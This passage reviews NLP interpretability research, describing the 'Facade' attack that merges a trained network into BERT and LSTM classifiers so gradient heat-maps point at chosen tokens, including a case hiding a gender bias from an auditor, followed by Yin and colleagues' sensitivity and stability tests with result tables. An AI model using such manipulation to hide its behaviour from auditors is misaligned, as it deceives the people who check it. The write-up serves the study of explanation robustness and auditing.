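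1. Train the Facade to give all classes nearly equal scores for any text, while concentrating its gradient-times-input on chosen tokens. The targets were either the first word or the stop words, which are common words such as "the" and "of".
2. Put the two networks side by side, with their embeddings joined into longer vectors and no connections between their layers.
3. Add their outputs. The original network determines the prediction, and the Facade dominates the gradient.

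A function can have a steep slope even if its value barely changes. For example, 0.001 × sin(10,000*x*) never exceeds 0.001, but its slope reaches 10. The merged classifier's dot product is the sum of the two networks' dot products, so a large dot product from the Facade outweighs the original network's.

The main score for each token in the experiments was the absolute value of its dot product, divided by the sum of these values across the text. The table gives the percentage of texts in which a target token had the highest score, before and after the merger. The biographies come from a task that involves distinguishing surgeons from physicians.

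| Classifier and target | Dot product | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, SST-2, first word | 8.3 → 99.5 | 2.2 → 2.8 |
| BERT, SST-2, stop words | 13.9 → 97.2 | 10.0 → 10.0 |
| BERT, SNLI, first word | 0.6 → 98.3 | 0.3 → 2.5 |
| BERT, SNLI, stop words | 5.1 → 79.2 | 4.0 → 3.9 |
| BERT, biographies, first word | 5.8 → 97.4 | 1.0 → 2.9 |
| BERT, biographies, stop words | 2.9 → 87.9 | 2.9 → 6.7 |
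| LSTM, SST-2, first word | 2.1 → 81.2 | 6.1 → 3.8 |
| LSTM, SST-2, stop words | 0.9 → 71.2 | 4.8 → 5.9 |

The merged BERT classifiers made the same predictions as the originals on 99% of SST-2 sentences and 98% of SNLI pairs. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, was almost as easy to manipulate as the dot product. The attack worked less well on question answering, where the first word had the highest dot product in only 49% of cases.

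Wang and colleagues tested the gradient norm through HotFlip, an attack that repeatedly replaces the token with the highest gradient norm until the label changes, but they didn't test it as a heat-map. With the original classifier, one replacement changed the label for 31.7% of SST-2 sentences. With the Facade aimed at the first word, HotFlip usually replaced that word first without changing the label, and 31.4% of sentences needed two replacements. The Facade had therefore redirected the gradient norm as well.

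The biographies show how someone could use this to hide a bias from an auditor who relies on the dot-product heat-map. Wang and colleagues removed most of the female surgeons and male physicians from the data so that the classifier would rely on gender. In the original classifier, gender pronouns had dot-product scores 15% above the average token. After the merger they were 56% below it, while accuracy changed by only 0.3 points.

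Wang and colleagues attribute the resistance of integrated gradients to implementation invariance, meaning that two models with equal outputs on all inputs get equal scores. But ordinary gradients have that property too. A more likely reason is that the Facade's output barely changes between the baseline and the text, so its integrated gradients are small next to the original network's. Two results support this. When applied to the Facade alone, integrated gradients ranked the first word highest in every SST-2 sentence. And when Wang and colleagues trained the original network to have small dot products before merging, integrated gradients ranked the first word highest in 47.8% of sentences.

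### What the attack implies for ordinary classifiers

The attack shows that a classifier's predictions don't determine its gradients. Training rewards correct outputs at the embeddings of real texts, and networks that give the same outputs there can have very different gradients. High accuracy is therefore no evidence that a gradient heat-map is faithful, even when nobody has tampered with the model.

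However, the attack doesn't show how often gradients mislead in ordinary classifiers, because Wang and colleagues had to train a network specifically to produce misleading gradients. The planted-word tests are better evidence on ordinary classifiers, and in those tests the gradient norm found nearly every planted word in BERT.

The manipulated heat-maps correctly show that the merged classifier is sensitive to tiny changes in the first word's embedding, but they are wrong about what the word contributes, which a user can check by deleting it. Wang and colleagues expect LIME and SHAP, which use only the model's outputs, to be unaffected by the Facade, and they recommend comparing methods that work as differently as possible. An auditor could also try to remove a Facade by training the model further, but this changes the model, so a new heat-map would not prove that the old one was manipulated.

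### Sensitivity and stability

*On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP* (Yin, Shi and colleagues, 2021) tests ordinary classifiers with two criteria, one that leaves every word in place and one that replaces a few words with synonyms.

Sensitivity is the size of the smallest perturbation to the top-scored tokens' embeddings that changes the predicted label. An iterative attack searches for this perturbation while holding the other embeddings fixed. The final value combines results for the top 10% to 50% of tokens. Lower values are better because a small perturbation should be enough to change the label if the tokens matter.

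The stability test measures how much a saliency ranking changes when a few words in the text are replaced with synonyms. A search replaces up to four words to make the new ranking as different as possible from the original, while keeping the change in the predicted class's probability to at most 0.1 for BERT or 0.2 for a BiLSTM. The score is the rank correlation between the two rankings, and higher is better.

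They trained each classifier three times and tested 200 texts per dataset. The first number in each cell is for the gradient L2 norm and the second for the dot product, both computed from the probability. AG News here has only two classes, world and business.

| Classifier and dataset | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower) | Sensitivity (lower) | Stability (higher) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
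| BERT, SST-2 | 0.371 / 0.257 | 0.286 / 0.371 | 0.546 / 0.814 | 0.850 / 0.336 |
| BERT, Yelp | 0.273 / 0.240 | 0.254 / 0.328 | 1.034 / 1.363 | 0.798 / 0.559 |
| BERT, AG News | 0.251 / 0.081 | 0.113 / 0.281 | 1.041 / 1.379 | 0.843 / 0.390 |
| BiLSTM, SST-2 | 0.196 / 0.520 | 0.256 / 0.036 | 3.448 / 4.327 | 0.860 / 0.692 |
| BiLSTM, Yelp | 0.139 / 0.610 | 0.108 / −0.057 | 9.438 / 11.719 | 0.887 / 0.810 |
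| BiLSTM, AG News | 0.061 / 0.345 | 0.187 / 0.006 | 10.485 / 13.286 | 0.812 / 0.773 |

On BERT, the norm beat the dot product on every measure. On the BiLSTM, the dot product was far better on the two removal measures, but the norm was better on sensitivity and stability. With the BiLSTM on AG News, the norm had about the same comprehensiveness as random scores (0.061 against 0.062) but much better sensitivity (10.485 against 13.712).

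Yin and colleagues suggest that the dot product does poorly in removal tests on BERT because its positive and negative terms cancel. They also suspect saturated gradients, and every dot product for "A very funny movie." was close to zero. Cancellation fits the results better, because saturation in the softmax can't change the ranking of tokens.

### How the criterion changes the ranking of methods

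The table gives the ranks of six of the nine methods on each criterion for the BiLSTM on SST-2. VaPGD, one of the paper's own methods, changes the embeddings in many small steps that lower the predicted class's probability, then scores each token by how far its embedding has moved. With one step, it ranks the tokens in the same order as the gradient norm.

| Method | Comprehensiveness | Sensitivity | Stability |
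|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1st | 6th | 9th |
| Integrated gradients | 2nd | 9th | 3rd |
| Occlusion | 3rd | 8th | 4th |
| Dot product | 7th | 5th | joint 6th |
| VaPGD | 8th | 1st | 1st |
| Gradient norm | 9th | 2nd | 2nd |

The norm's success on sensitivity follows largely from its definition. If the output were linear near the text, the smallest change to a token that flips the label would be the output's distance from the decision boundary divided by the token's gradient norm. With a distance of 0.1, "not" in the earlier example would need a change of 0.19 and "good" would need 0.32. Ranking tokens by the norm would then be optimal. VaPGD has a similar advantage because it uses the same kind of attack as the test. The changed embeddings also needn't correspond to any real word, so a good sensitivity result doesn't show that replacing the word would matter.

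Sensitivity, unlike comprehensiveness, also rewards a method for finding words that oppose the label. For example, in a text that BERT labelled positive, an adversarial change to the embedding of "hate" could turn the label negative.

Stability is less closely tied to any one score, but it has other weaknesses. The test searches for the worst case, so any randomness in a method lowers its measured stability, which probably explains some of LIME's poor result. Some of the "synonyms" also change the meaning, such as "trillion" for "billion". The classifier may then reach a similar probability for different reasons, in which case a faithful score should change. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that low stability can come from the model as well as the method.

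Other attacks replace words to change the explanation without changing the predicted label. *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing* (2021) did this for integrated gradients and LIME. *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers* (2022) used five datasets and six architectures, and found that every explanation method and model it tested was vulnerable. To allow for imperfect synonyms, *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers* (2022) defines robustness by how much the attribution scores change relative to how noticeable the change to the text is.

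Yin and colleagues also applied the removal and sensitivity tests to a parser, which predicts the grammatical structure of a sentence. In "I saw a cat with a telescope", the parser must attach "with" to either "saw" or "cat". On 100 such sentences, the norm and the dot product had almost equal comprehensiveness (0.156 and 0.152), but the norm had much better sensitivity (3.373 against 5.257, where lower is better). Removing words changed the rest of the parse more than perturbing their embeddings did, so comprehensiveness is harder to interpret for this task.
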